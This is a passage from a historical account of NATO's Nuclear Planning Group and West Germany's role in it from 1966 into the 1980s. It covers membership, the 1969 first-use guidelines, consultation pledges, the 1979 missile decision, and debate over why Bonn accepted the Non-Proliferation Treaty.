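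The full council met over the next two days. It accepted a Belgian proposal to study how the world had changed since 1949 and what the alliance should now do to be "a factor for a durable peace", in the words of NATO's communiqué. At the same meetings, ministers were giving West Germany a place in nuclear planning and looking for ways to reduce tension with the Soviet Union.

### How five or six seats became seven

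The two-level design dealt with the question of how many allies to include, which had nearly wrecked the Select Committee in 1965. Any ally could join the NDAC, which Brosio would chair and which would probably meet when ministers were gathering anyway. The NPG could then stay small. Its members worked for the NDAC, so in principle no ally was excluded from nuclear affairs, although most of the secrets would stay within the NPG.

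In September the plan was for an NPG of five or six members. The United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy would be permanent, and one or two others would rotate each year. By mid-December the number had risen to seven. On 19 December the NDAC named Canada, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey, Britain and the United States for a first term from January 1967 to June 1968. Greece would take over Turkey's seat partway through.

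NATO did not explain the increase in its announcements, but the aim may have been to include Canada and the Netherlands, the two countries that had most wanted a place in November 1965 and had missed out. They joined the five members of the working group to make seven. At the November meeting, Healey had summed up the Dutch position with a joke, recorded in a U.S. State Department telegram: "If working group had only four members it would lack its fifth wheel". Counting Greece's half-term, all of the Special Committee's ten original members except Belgium and Denmark now had a seat or the promise of one, and it probably helped that nobody had to draw lots again.

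Bonn cared more about whether its own seat was permanent than about the number of members. The public announcement did not distinguish between permanent and rotating members and listed all seven for the same term. But the September plan gave West Germany a permanent place, and Alberque counts it among the permanent members, along with the United States and Britain. This was better than Bonn's position would have been in the Atlantic Nuclear Force, which had separate parts for nuclear and non-nuclear members. In the NPG, the West German minister had a permanent seat like the British minister's, while the Dutch and Canadian ministers had rotating ones. France, whose nuclear status Bonn also resented, had chosen not to take part.

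The members also disagreed about who should chair the group. McNamara had chaired the working group, and his staff had drafted its papers. Brosio, the secretary general, wanted to chair the NPG so that he could coordinate nuclear planning with NATO's other planning. According to Hughes, the United States and the other four members of the working group opposed this in September and would agree only that he should attend or send someone. By March 1967 they had dropped their opposition, and NATO announced that Brosio would chair the first meeting.

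Brosio's gains are harder to judge. Ilenia Santin, who worked from his archives, writes that his role as chairman was limited, that he faced American dissent, and that he had his own doubts about the group. She finds that he still promoted his ideas there, including on the guidelines the group later wrote for tactical weapons, and earned a reputation as an expert on nuclear issues. For Bonn, a neutral chairman was at least better than an American one. But Brosio had only the nuclear information that the nuclear powers gave him, and McNamara still controlled most of it.

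### Why there was no vote

The NPG discussed nuclear plans in peacetime and reported to the NDAC, which advised the council. NPG members had no vote on the use of nuclear weapons, and neither the NPG nor the NDAC could release a warhead.

American law was one obstacle to anything more. Since 1946 it had kept American warheads under American control until the president released them, and Foster had told German ministers in July that Congress was unlikely to change it. The treaty was another obstacle. In January 1966 Johnson had assured Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, that the United States would not put any non-nuclear country in a position to launch nuclear weapons unless a nuclear power expressly agreed at the time. Later that year Foster told Dobrynin that the United States would never give up its veto over its own weapons. A committee that could order a launch by majority vote would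 have broken both assurances and confirmed Dobrynin's 1963 prediction that the Germans would start by asking for majority votes.

These objections do not apply to a vote that could only stop a launch. Such a vote would not have let West Germany fire anything, and for a country with so many foreign warheads on its soil, it might have been more useful than a vote to launch. Washington had already agreed to an Italian right of consent over American weapons in Italy. But in a committee of seven, a right to block would have let any member stop a launch, and Bonn had as much reason as Washington to fear what Soviet leaders would conclude from that. A narrower right for each host country to block the use of weapons on its own territory was easier to defend, and Bonn raised the role of host countries at the NPG's first meeting.

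### The first meeting

The seven ministers met in Washington on 6 and 7 April 1967. Schröder represented West Germany. The Dutch minister, Willem den Toom, had chaired the Special Committee's communications group and had just replaced de Jong.

McNamara led the discussion of strategic forces and missile defense. In February 1966 the working group had agreed only that the size of NATO's nuclear forces was adequate. According to NATO's account of this meeting, the ministers concluded that both the size of the strategic forces and "the plans for employing them" were adequate. If Schröder accepted this, he was approving American war plans as well as the size of American forces, though the announcement does not indicate how much of the plans he had seen.

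The ministers discussed the technical, strategic and financial sides of missile defense, including Soviet deployments and the American research program, and agreed to keep the subject under review. McNamara reported on his government's approaches to Moscow about slowing the arms race and promised to keep the allies informed.

Healey led the session on tactical weapons. The ministers again found the number of weapons adequate, but they decided to review the mix of types regularly and commissioned several studies of how NATO might use the weapons. Turkey's minister, Ahmet Topaloglu, led a session on atomic demolition munitions, nuclear charges that troops would place in the ground to block an invader. The group ordered more studies on those.

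Schröder's subject was the role of host countries in planning and using nuclear weapons, and no country had more at stake in it than West Germany. The ministers noted that the NPG and NATO's Military Committee gave governments an opportunity "to exert a direct influence on nuclear planning". They also agreed to study specific aspects of the question and discuss it again in Ankara in September. The official summary records no right of consent and no promise to consult a host before firing nuclear weapons from its soil. But a West German minister had raised the question himself, as an item on the agenda of a permanent committee.

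The visit also gave Bonn some of the status it wanted. On the second day Johnson received the ministers at the White House. According to NATO's summary of the president's diary, they arrived at 12:06 and posed with him for a photograph in the Flower Garden at 12:25, and he was back in the Oval Office by 12:30.

### Was there a deal?

None of these documents records an explicit deal in which Bonn received its seat in return for giving up hardware or accepting the NPT. Erhard came closest on hardware in September 1966, when he told Johnson that nobody expected a joint force any longer so long as Germans knew what voice they would have. This was a condition of sorts, but Erhard was describing what people expected. In that remark he neither promised to drop the demand nor mentioned the treaty, and he left office before NATO created the group.

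The nearest statement on the treaty is by Hughes, who wrote that Bonn "would now apparently be willing" to join one if its minimum desires for security and status were met "in some appropriate way". This is an American official's cautious reading of the German position. He thought those minimum desires might still include some form of hardware, so he was not sure that a seat alone would be enough.

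Alberque finds that from December 1965 American officials saw the working group as a replacement for the MLF and a precondition for a non-proliferation agreement, although some people in the State Department and in Bonn resisted the idea. Foster followed the same logic in August 1966 when he advised that, once Bonn accepted that the MLF was dead, the Americans should tell Moscow. They would judge the Soviets serious about a treaty if Moscow accepted NATO's existing arrangements and the allies' right to consult. Under his plan the Americans would bargain with Moscow, and Bonn would simply be told that one of its options had gone. By December the two superpowers had agreed on wording that ruled out a jointly owned force but did not restrict consultation.

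That month, during the NATO meetings in Paris at which defense ministers created the NPG with a seat for West Germany, Rusk showed the draft treaty to Brandt and four other foreign ministers. Yet the communiqué covers non-proliferation and the new group in separate paragraphs and does not connect them. When Foster visited Bonn in January 1967, West German diplomats asked him twelve detailed questions about the draft, and he assured them that it would allow nuclear consultation. They wanted to be sure that the treaty would let them keep the seat, which is different from offering to sign in order to get it.

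The link was therefore tacit, and both governments had reasons to leave it that way. Washington had spent more than a year telling Bonn that the committee came in addition to a joint force, and it could not now say that it was offering the committee in exchange for abandoning that force without admitting that this had been untrue. An explicit link would also have committed Bonn to a treaty whose article on inspections the Americans and Soviets had not yet agreed. Only the British had pressed for an explicit link, in July, and von Hassel had held them to milder wording. Schröder could therefore take his seat in April 1967 without promising to sign anything, and McNamara did not have to say how much Schröder's views would count.

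## What the seat gave Bonn, 1967 to the 1980s

The NPG's defense ministers met about twice a year and had held six meetings by November 1969. Between meetings, the members' ambassadors to NATO carried on the work, with a staff group of officials below them. One or two governments would write a study, the officials and ambassadors would go over it, and the ministers would discuss it and record their points of agreement in a minute. The public saw only a short communiqué.

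US Secretary of State William Rogers described the early studies to President Nixon in *The State of European Thinking about the NATO Tactical Nuclear Weapons Issue* (1969). The Americans had written one on demonstrative use, which meant firing a nuclear weapon into the air or at an empty area to show that NATO was serious. They argued that the attacker might retaliate anyway, and that the more obviously a shot was a demonstration, the less it would deter. When the ministers discussed the paper in October 1968, they agreed that NATO should have the option but should aim any demonstration at a real target. In a war in central Europe, that target could easily be in East or West Germany.

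Rogers thought the group had made ministers more aware of their choices without producing clearer policies. Using nuclear weapons early would limit the loss of territory, but leaders would want time to decide. Firing only a few might avoid escalation, but would leave NATO open to a much larger reply. None of the studies had shown how NATO could use more than a small fraction of its weapons "without destroying most of Europe". Rogers was sure the allies would admit that the stockpile of about 7,000 weapons was militarily excessive. But he warned of serious political trouble if Washington proposed a cut, because Europeans would fear that the cuts would never stop.

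The studies changed some German minds. Many allied commanders and some governments favored buried atomic demolition munitions, arguing that a weapon used only on NATO's own territory was clearly defensive. To be useful, the charges would have to go off early and near the border, so some allies wanted the US president to authorize commanders in advance to use them. The Americans refused. According to Rogers, the Germans "noticeably cooled" on the weapon once they had examined the destruction it could cause in Germany. This was the "nuclear education" that McNamara had wanted for them, and it helped Bonn judge its own interests.

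### The British–German guidelines

At their October 1968 meeting in Bonn, the ministers asked Britain and West Germany to draft "tentative political guidelines" for NATO's military authorities on the first tactical use of nuclear weapons. The European members had pressed for guidelines, while the Americans had urged more study first. Officials working for Healey and Schröder started in November. Washington asked the two governments to keep in touch as they wrote, and Rogers expected little trouble. He thought a compromise would probably land near the middle, because Britain had nuclear weapons and was not on the continent, while West Germany was on the continent and had no nuclear weapons.

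Bonn still wanted both a threat of early nuclear use and limits on the damage to Germany. By January 1969 the two teams disagreed only on whether the guidelines should cover advance authority for commanders and whether they should limit the weapons' explosive power, and so their fallout, according to where NATO used them. Such limits would have mattered most to West Germany, though Rogers did not record which side wanted them.

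The collaboration worried some Labour MPs in Britain. In April Hugh Jenkins asked Healey to end his discussions with the West Germans, and Healey again answered only "No" (Hansard, 1969). Two weeks later Frank Allaun suggested that while Healey might think the work gave NATO more control over future German nuclear activity, Bonn might support it "for exactly the opposite reason". Healey conceded that "everything is possible" but defended the group (Hansard, 1969).

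When the ministers met in London on 29 and 30 May, they welcomed the progress on the guidelines but ordered more work before approving them, according to Hansard's *North Atlantic Treaty Organisation*. In October Willy Brandt became chancellor and Helmut Schmidt replaced Schröder at the defense ministry, so Schmidt represented West Germany when the NPG approved the guidelines at Airlie House in Virginia on 11 and 12 November. In December NATO's Defence Planning Committee, which was in effect the council without France, adopted the Provisional Political Guidelines for the Initial Defensive Tactical Use of Nuclear Weapons, along with general guidelines on consultation.

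The guidelines set out what kind of first use commanders should plan for and propose, but the president still had to release each warhead. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Britain in NATO* (2009) is therefore wrong to describe the guidelines as authorizing the use of nuclear forces.

Bonn came closest to getting what it wanted on the purpose of NATO's first use of nuclear weapons. Under the guidelines, that first use would mainly signal resolve and persuade the attacker to stop. This suited West Germany, because signaling takes far fewer warheads than fighting a battle. The ministers had already preferred hitting real targets to hitting empty ground.

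Bonn got less on territory, because NATO's strategy still kept early strikes off Soviet soil. It also got no commitment on timing. The Americans would not give commanders advance authority, and in discussing demolition munitions, NPG members had come to accept that they could not count on an early release. The guidelines covered only initial use, so NATO still had not agreed what to do if that use failed as a signal.

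### Special weight and the 1968 assurance

Bonn also wanted assurance that Washington would consult it before using nuclear weapons. In April 1967, Schröder raised the role of host countries, which his government wanted to have a "special influence" on decisions. A year later, according to *No Annihilation Without Representation*, the allies agreed to give "special weight" to the views of the countries most directly affected. These were the country on or from whose territory NATO would use the weapon, the country providing the warhead, and the country providing or manning the launcher.

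Under the rule, West Germany would often qualify twice, as the territory involved and as the owner of the launcher, but the United States would qualify whenever the warhead was American, which was nearly always. The rule gave no country a veto.

In the summer of 1968 Brosio sent governments a questionnaire about how consultation would work. He asked who could start it, which body would hold it, and whether the allies should try to reach a common judgment on the timing, place, type and number of weapons. Every NPG member except the United States replied, and in December their ambassadors agreed on much of the procedure. They thought requests for consultation should go to the council or the Defence Planning Committee, governments should be able to give their views there, and the secretary general should pass those views to the nuclear powers. The nuclear power concerned would then make the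 final decision, whether or not the allies were unanimous.

The British and Canadian representatives went further and suggested that the allies should be able to block nuclear use even after the president had released the weapons. American officials objected that an enemy could then paralyze NATO by destroying a single channel of communication. Privately, the Americans saw no obligation to consult NATO even about a formal request from the supreme commander until Washington had tentatively decided to grant it. In February 1969 Melvin Laird, the new defense secretary, told Brosio that detailed procedures might tempt the Soviets to test NATO's resolve.

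Washington softened its tone that July, when Nixon approved a change Laird had proposed to the American position on requests for release. The White House's *Your Memorandum on NATO Consultation for Release of Nuclear Weapons* (1969) also told Laird to avoid "any peremptory rejection of further discussion". The allies got agreed guidelines that December, but the American view of the purpose of consultation hardly changed. In May 1974 Donald Rumsfeld, then the American ambassador to NATO, told his colleagues that consultation "does not have as an objective the development of a collective view".

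Bonn got a firmer promise outside the NPG. In November 1967 it asked Washington for a formal arrangement covering the "selective" use of nuclear weapons, meaning limited strikes rather than all-out war. According to the National Security Archive, Bonn wanted its consent to be required for any such use of weapons based in West Germany. *No Annihilation Without Representation* describes a more modest request: immediate notice of any request to use weapons "from or on German soil", joint consultations before a decision, and a right to confirm any selective use by German forces.

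The two governments had largely finished negotiating by March 1968, when Johnson approved the terms. He and Kiesinger exchanged letters that September. Most of the documents were still classified or incomplete in 2005, but the Archive's editors could establish the main terms. The United States would have to consult Bonn before making selective use of nuclear weapons stationed in West Germany, and the two governments would set up a hot line for these consultations. Bonn got no say in a general release of nuclear weapons. The U.S. State Department's official history describes the arrangements as satisfying German requests for "sovereign rights in the nuclear field". That description is generous, because Bonn had only a promise of consultation, while Italy had a right of consent and Britain had a promise of joint decision.

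The Americans kept Britain and West Germany from learning of each other's arrangements. They were dismayed in late 1969 to learn that Schmidt had told Healey about the German one. Schmidt and other officials in Bonn expressed regret and agreed to confine knowledge of it to "a very small circle". In 1972 Bonn again sought reassurance from Nixon that it would have a chance to influence a decision to release nuclear weapons.

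| Who promised | When | Weapons covered | What Bonn could expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO allies | 1968 | Any used on or from West German soil, or fired by German launchers | "Special weight" for its views if NATO consulted |
| United States | September 1968 | American weapons in West Germany, selective use only | Consultation before use, by hot line |
| Britain | 1971 | British weapons stored in West Germany | The prime minister would consult the chancellor directly, but did not need the chancellor's agreement |
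| France | February 1986 | French tactical weapons aimed at targets in West Germany | A pledge to consult, with no working procedure by the end of the Cold War |

France was the last to make its promise, and that promise had the least backing. From 1974 France had short-range missiles that it would probably have fired at an invading army inside West Germany, and for more than a decade it refused to discuss them with Bonn. France was also the only nuclear-armed ally that stayed out of the NPG. This suggests that membership made a difference, although the refusal may also reflect France's general unwillingness to let allies limit its nuclear decisions.

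### A request to fire from German soil

Suppose Soviet divisions had broken through in West Germany in the early 1980s, and a German corps commander wanted to stop them by firing American nuclear warheads from German guns.

The commander sends the request up to NATO's supreme commander, who decides whether to put it to governments. NATO's communications were slow, so in exercises commanders sent a warning, called a Whiskey message, before the request itself, called a Romeo message. In 1982 the supreme commander told US senators he would send an even earlier notice, to "get the political authorities thinking in terms of giving this permission". The request would then go at the same time to NATO headquarters, every member's defense ministry, and Washington and London.

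The allies' ambassadors would meet at headquarters in Brussels as the Defence Planning Committee. In WINTEX-75, a 1975 exercise, they heard from the Military Committee, then discussed the request, and the secretary general passed their views to the nuclear powers. In the corps commander's case, the West German ambassador would present Bonn's views, which would get special weight because the guns were West German and stood on West German soil. Meanwhile, the American president would call the chancellor on the hot line. The NPG itself would have no part in these consultations.

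The president would then decide without a vote. If he refused, nobody else could release the warheads. If he agreed, the order would go to the supreme commander, and American custodians would hand the warheads to the German gunners. In principle, Bonn could still order its soldiers not to fire, unless they had already fired on NATO's orders.

If the corps was collapsing, the president could skip most of these steps, because the Athens Guidelines promised consultation only if time allowed.

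The exercises did little to reassure Bonn. In 1968 a participant noticed how hard staff officers worked to make the military situation sound desperate enough for political leaders to approve a request. After the 1975 exercise, the West German ambassador complained that other governments, unlike Bonn, had not sent senior people. German leaders had practiced being consulted, but mostly with people who would not make the decisions in a war. An American review of the 1977 exercise found that players tended to skip the hard political decisions.

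### When the first strike fails

The 1969 guidelines left open what NATO should do if it fired a few nuclear weapons and the attack continued. The Americans had been pressing the group to look beyond first use since before the guidelines existed. Many allies were reluctant because, as Rogers understood, a serious plan for larger strikes would show Europeans how much of Europe the strikes would destroy, while an open refusal to plan them would weaken the threat meant to prevent the war.

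NPG members studied follow-on use in the early 1970s. They found that a second round of limited strikes might give NATO a short-lived local advantage, but that neither side would gain much if the Warsaw Pact answered in kind. Ministers could not turn these findings into instructions for commanders, and NATO did not agree on general guidelines for later strikes until 1986. The failure spared Bonn an agreed plan that would have had to specify how much of Germany NATO was prepared to hit. But it also meant that the rules West Germany had helped write covered only the first few nuclear weapons used in a war.

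A smaller study, begun in 1974, of what NATO should tell the enemy when it used nuclear weapons also stalled. A warning sent before NATO had decided to use them would be an ultimatum and might provoke the Soviets to strike first, while a message sent after the decision could only explain what was about to happen. Allies also disagreed about whether the message should be public or secret. After an exercise in 1983, officials noted that the procedures were still not formal.

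Washington sometimes left Bonn out altogether. In June 1973 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to consult each other urgently whenever there was a risk of nuclear war. American officials had discussed the text with the British but not with all the allies. Georg Leber, the West German defense minister, told the Americans that many German officials read it as obliging the two powers to talk before either used nuclear weapons, which would undermine NATO's strategy. The Americans replied that their obligations to allies had not changed. Even so, most of the NPG had learned late about an agreement that might affect the timing of a decision to use nuclear weapons, which the group had been discussing for six years.

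### The neutron weapon, 1977–78

In June 1977 the *Washington Post* reported that the US government was funding a new warhead for short-range missiles and artillery. The enhanced radiation warhead, or neutron bomb, would kill tank crews with radiation while producing less blast and heat than other battlefield warheads. NATO would have fired it mainly at Soviet armor in Germany. Supporters thought the reduced blast and heat would spare German towns. Opponents feared that a less destructive weapon would be easier to use. Egon Bahr, a leading Social Democrat and Brandt's close adviser, called it a perversion of human thinking.

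President Jimmy Carter did not want to build a weapon that its main host might refuse, so he asked the Europeans to commit to accepting it before he approved production. Schmidt, chancellor since 1974, would not take responsibility for that choice and argued that production was a matter for the United States alone. West Germany would take the warheads only after arms control talks had been given time to produce a result, and only if at least one other continental European country took them too.

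By March 1978 officials had negotiated a compromise along these lines, and NATO was about to announce it. Carter then backed out, and on 7 April he publicly deferred production. Schmidt, who had spent months defending an unpopular weapon to his own party, was furious.

The allies consulted at length over the neutron bomb, though the affair is often remembered as a failure of consultation. Carter gave Bonn a larger say than McNamara ever had, over whether the weapon would exist, and Schmidt tried to give most of that say back. Like a Danish government in the 1950s, he worried that if voters knew their government could influence a nuclear decision, they would press it to say no. The outcome was even less welcome, because Carter made the final decision by himself after a year of asking for allied views.

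### The missile decision of 1979

During the neutron dispute, the NPG began its most consequential work. At Bari in Italy in October 1977, ministers set up the High Level Group, a body of senior defense ministry officials chaired by an American, to examine NATO's nuclear weapons in Europe. The Soviet Union was deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach all of Western Europe. That same month, Schmidt warned in a London lecture that superpower arms talks would leave such weapons out.

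Early in 1978 the officials concluded that NATO needed more weapons able to reach the Soviet Union from Europe. By the following year they had worked out the types and numbers, and on 12 December 1979 NATO's ministers decided to deploy 572 American missiles: 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles in West Germany, and 464 cruise missiles in West Germany, Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. In the same decision, the ministers offered the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons.

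The missile decision is the best evidence that the allies could change American policy. *The Case for Nuclear Consultation with NATO* (Lutsch 2016) finds that Britain and West Germany pushed a reluctant US government to agree to the missiles. Both allies wanted them because, unlike battlefield weapons, the missiles could hit targets in the Soviet Union.

Schmidt also shaped the terms. Kieninger (2020), in *Promoting Integration and Avoiding Isolation*, counts him among the architects of the decision and stresses his refusal to let West Germany be the only country with new missiles. In October 1978 Schmidt told Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, that Germany had "two weak spots", Berlin and Auschwitz, and that these would limit what it could do for thirty years. Italy met his condition by accepting cruise missiles. Schmidt preferred that neither side have such missiles.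 President Ronald Reagan made this the American negotiating position in November 1981, and the two superpowers agreed to it in the 1987 treaty.

It is harder to tell how much of this Bonn owed to its seat in the NPG. German officials in the NPG's High Level Group helped decide what kind of missiles to ask for and how many. But the key political meeting was on Guadeloupe in January 1979, between Schmidt and the leaders of the United States, Britain and France. France was not in the NPG, and Italy, a permanent member, was not invited. Carter also had his own reason to go ahead, because after the neutron affair he could not risk looking indecisive again.

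Bonn did not ask for dual-key control of the new missiles. When British ministers considered asking for it in March 1983, they noted that domestic politics prevented the Germans from taking "even an indirect share in control" of a weapon that could reach Soviet territory. Bonn had wanted roughly that kind of share twenty years earlier, through the Multilateral Force (MLF).

### How much influence?

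Historians who think the seat gave Bonn real influence usually start with the 1969 guidelines. Lutsch calls their adoption an exemplary case of consultation. He writes that the drafting exposed real conflicts of interest but also showed that allies could learn from one another and reach a compromise that reassured the front-line states. He quotes Healey, who wondered in the NPG in 1969 why front-line countries would leave vital decisions to "those furthest away from the battle area". Healey answered that they would go on doing so if they had been able to think the problem through in peacetime and agree in principle on what to do.

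*No Annihilation Without Representation* is more skeptical. It argues that NATO's governments kept the process for deciding on nuclear use vague because clear rules would have exposed their disagreements, and that this protected the alliance's unity in peacetime at the risk of chaos in a war. Some of the American documents support this reading. In January 1969 Rogers advised Nixon to look for ways of "showing good faith and forward movement" on consultation without giving up any freedom of action. He also passed on the American ambassador to NATO's view that accepting some general principles might "defuse the issue for some time to come". The allies agreed on general principles later that year.

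Rogers also reported that the European allies wanted something concrete to show their parliaments and publics, so his proposal was not simply a way to fool them.

Other critics doubted that the guidelines changed NATO's military plans and forces much. In 1986 the Federation of American Scientists published an argument that NATO's arsenal and war plans put operational flexibility ahead of political control, "despite political guidelines to the contrary". If so, Bonn had helped to write rules that commanders did not fully follow. Schmid reports in *Nukleares Skalpell oder Damoklesschwert* that Nixon privately dismissed both flexible response and the nuclear umbrella in February 1969, while British and German officials were drafting guidelines for a strategy based on them.

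The two sides are partly judging different things, West Germany's influence on peacetime doctrine and its influence on a wartime decision. Kieninger writes that the NPG gave West Germany a greater voice in decisions on using nuclear weapons. That is right for peacetime doctrine, since German officials drafted half of the 1969 guidelines and helped design the 1979 deployment, but it is too strong for a decision in wartime. Bonn had promises that its allies would listen to it, the best of which it had negotiated separately with Washington, and nobody ever had to keep them. NATO's anniversary history, which credits the group with voicing "the interests and aspirations of all the Allies", does not distinguish between the two kinds of influence.

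Bonn's influence also depended on its role as a host for American nuclear weapons, which predated the NPG. Lutsch's *The Persistent Legacy* calls West Germany the "main host" for these weapons in Europe, and Washington could not easily station new ones there against Bonn's will. The neutron warhead and the 1979 missiles both needed German agreement, and Schmidt used that to set conditions. In the NPG, German ministers could learn enough to know which conditions to set, and could raise them before the Americans had decided.

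At the end of the 1980s, Bonn showed how far its influence could go. After the 1987 treaty removed the longer-range missiles, NATO planned to replace Lance, a short-range missile that would have hit targets in East and West Germany. The politician Volker Rühe said, "The shorter the missile, the deader the German." Chancellor Helmut Kohl's government opposed the replacement despite heavy pressure from the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, and in May 1989 NATO put off the decision. Three months later Brent Scowcroft, the American national security adviser, wrote to President George H. W. Bush that Germany's rejection of the alliance's position had been "unprecedented". By 1990 the allies had dropped the new missile.

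## Whether consultation caused West German restraint, 1966 to 1975

In the decade after McNamara proposed his committee, Bonn gave up both a share in a jointly owned nuclear force and any weapon of its own. The share would have given it "a limited say" over the control of Western nuclear weapons, according to *The Long Shadow of the Past* (2024). Bonn did not revive its demand for one after Erhard's concession of September 1966. The NPT ruled out most of the options for a national weapon that Adenauer's 1954 pledge had left open, including making one abroad or accepting one from an ally.

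NATO created the NPG in December 1966, and its ministers first met in April 1967. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, and West Germany signed it on 28 November 1969. The Bundestag, its parliament, voted on ratification in February 1974, and the government ratified the treaty on 2 May 1975. West Germany had its NPG seat for more than two and a half years before it signed and for eight years before it ratified. The seat alone cannot have been enough to make it do either, though it may have helped.

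### A fading demand and an unwelcome treaty

If a seat on the Nuclear Planning Group gave West Germany what it wanted, German pressure for nuclear hardware should have faded as the group proved useful, and the officials who knew the group best should have been the most willing to accept the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

West German pressure did fade, and von Hassel's statements grew weaker over the first half of 1966. *Bonn und die Bombe* (Kuentzel 2014) titles its account of the outcome "Nuclear Planning Group instead of MLF". But the joint force was failing anyway, and Hughes named the committee as only one of several reasons for the change.

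Bonn also still wanted other kinds of nuclear hardware. German F-104G Starfighters were assigned to carry American nuclear bombs under two-key control, and throughout the 1960s the Pentagon wanted to move them to conventional missions. The pressure peaked in July 1966, when McNamara raised it with NATO's defense ministers. According to Lutsch, German officials saw this as an attempt to remove some of the nuclear weapons from their forces, perhaps so that the United States could fight a nuclear war confined to one region. They objected so strongly that Washington agreed to leave most of the squadrons in their nuclear role for the time being. That same month, Bonn was giving up on a joint nuclear fleet that nobody would build, and von Hassel was asking only that nobody rule out a joint force.

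Bonn found the Non-Proliferation Treaty harder to accept. Malin (1967) wrote *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* to brief American officials traveling to Adenauer's funeral, about two weeks after the NPG's first meeting. Malin traced Bonn's objections to an unspoken reluctance to give up access to nuclear weapons permanently while Moscow still blocked German reunification. Many important Christian Democrats had seen the MLF as a way to regain international stature, and the treaty closed that route. Germans also resented that Washington had agreed on a draft with Moscow before consulting its allies. Malin expected changes in the treaty's wording to remove many of the difficulties, and did not mention the NPG.

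Nine months later, in January 1968, the atmosphere at a meeting of the West German National Defense Council was "heavy and despondent", according to Lanoszka's *Atomic Assurance* (2018). Kiesinger complained that the treaty's inflexibility endangered the country's long-term security. Lanoszka regards the NPG as a defeat for Bonn, because its creation ended any prospect of shared ownership and offered only consultation in return.

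Wilhelm Grewe knew the NPG's work well as West Germany's ambassador to NATO, and he was also one of the most knowledgeable opponents of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In September 1968 he judged that the treaty's failure would benefit NATO and was probably even a condition of the alliance's "future viability", according to the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*. His example counts against the idea that taking part in consultation made German officials content to sign.

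Lutsch finds that West Germany was perceived in the early 1970s as "fully satisfied" with its place in the nuclear order, particularly because so few countries belonged to the NPG. He cites a December 1972 message from the American embassy in Bonn. West Germany had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty three years earlier, so its satisfaction might help explain why it ratified the treaty but cannot explain why it signed.

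Bonn also kept worrying that signing the treaty might cost it its seat. In July 1968 Franz Josef Strauss, by then finance minister, sent Brandt a note that he said came from French friends. It warned that Moscow might exploit the treaty's vague ban on "indirect" transfers of control to push West Germany toward neutrality. A related fear was that Moscow might later call any part in NATO's nuclear arrangements a violation. The Americans answered with interpretations under which the treaty did not cover allied consultation and planning so long as nobody transferred weapons or control over them. German diplomats asked for these assurances so often that their American colleagues became annoyed.

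A treaty that banned consultation would therefore have been much harder for Bonn to sign. Helmut Schmidt told West European parliamentarians in December 1969 that it was of "decisive importance" that NATO's nuclear arrangements not be obstructed. Bonn's seat in the Nuclear Planning Group helped make signing acceptable, even if it did not give Bonn a reason to sign.

### Threats to withdraw protection

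The political scientist Gene Gerzhoy thinks American threats were decisive. In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), he argues from the history of 1954 to 1969 that security guarantees may not be enough to keep an ally from seeking the bomb, and that the protector may also have to threaten to abandon the ally.

Miller (2016) sets out the argument in *Article Review 50*. A country in danger can never be sure that its protector will stay, so it wants a guarantee and its own weapons in case the guarantee fails. To stop it from getting them, the protector threatens to leave if the ally continues its weapons program and promises to stay if the ally gives it up. The threat works only if the ally depends heavily on the protector's forces. West Germany did, and according to this argument, it gave up its nuclear ambitions because Washington combined coercion with assurances.

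The best evidence comes from a conversation in Washington on 23 February 1968 between Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, and Rainer Barzel, who led the Christian Democrats in parliament and had come as Kiesinger's envoy. Rostow told Barzel that if West Germany refused to sign the treaty and decided to defend itself with its own nuclear weapons, it would tear the alliance apart and enter a period in which "you might well be destroyed". Gerzhoy also points out that Kiesinger, who had seemed hostile to the treaty early in 1967, was privately reassuring the Americans by the end of that year that Bonn would not block it.

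Rostow's blunt warning applied to a country that both rejected the treaty and built a bomb. Lanoszka objects that Bonn had already decided against building one, so the warning did not apply to it. He also finds that Barzel left the threat out of his written summary for Kiesinger, and suggests that Kiesinger's early hostility may have been a bargaining position. Jonas Schneider, who argued the case with Gerzhoy in their *Correspondence* (2016), and Makreeta Lahti have pointed out that the Johnson administration chose "patience, explanation and friendly persuasion" over ruthlessness.

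The timing also fits poorly with Gerzhoy's argument that American pressure caused West German restraint. Kiesinger never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and his successor, Brandt, signed it 21 months after Rostow's warning, when Nixon was president and the Americans were applying little pressure. According to one document from the time, this "absence of pressure" helped reduce emotional resistance in West Germany.

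After Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, Kiesinger had the foreign office examine what would happen if Bonn did not sign the treaty. Grewe expected "a severe stress test" if the treaty failed for lack of a German signature, but thought West Germany could get through it as a member of NATO. Swidbert Schnippenkötter, the government's commissioner for disarmament, expected little substantive harm and "a certain annoyance" among American Democrats. Helmut Allardt, the ambassador in Moscow, advised signing in London and Washington under certain conditions, but not signing in Moscow until the Soviets behaved better.

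These answers do not seem written for a government that feared losing its protector. But Grewe and Schnippenkötter both wanted to block the treaty, so they had reason to play down the consequences of refusing it. Otto Hauber, a specialist in the same ministry, reached a different conclusion and could find no "common denominator" with the ambassadors.

American threats worked poorly in a related dispute over whether Bonn would buy enough American weapons to offset the dollars that American troops spent in West Germany. McNamara told the German defense minister that the United States could not accept the drain on its gold without these payments, and he linked them to the number of troops. Erhard's government promised to pay and then fell behind. In the first year of the 1964 agreement, it paid $267 million of the $1.14 billion due. The threat to withdraw troops was hard to make credible because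 the Americans also wanted them in Germany, to deter the Soviet Union and to keep the Germans from becoming neutral or acquiring nuclear weapons.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that in 1963, after Adenauer signed a friendship treaty with de Gaulle, Washington intervened in West German politics to speed Adenauer's replacement by the more pro-American Erhard. Lanoszka replies that Adenauer's party had agreed after the 1961 election that he would step down. Washington did get Bonn to sign the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests above ground. West German leaders disliked the treaty mainly because East Germany could sign it too and might gain diplomatic recognition by doing so.

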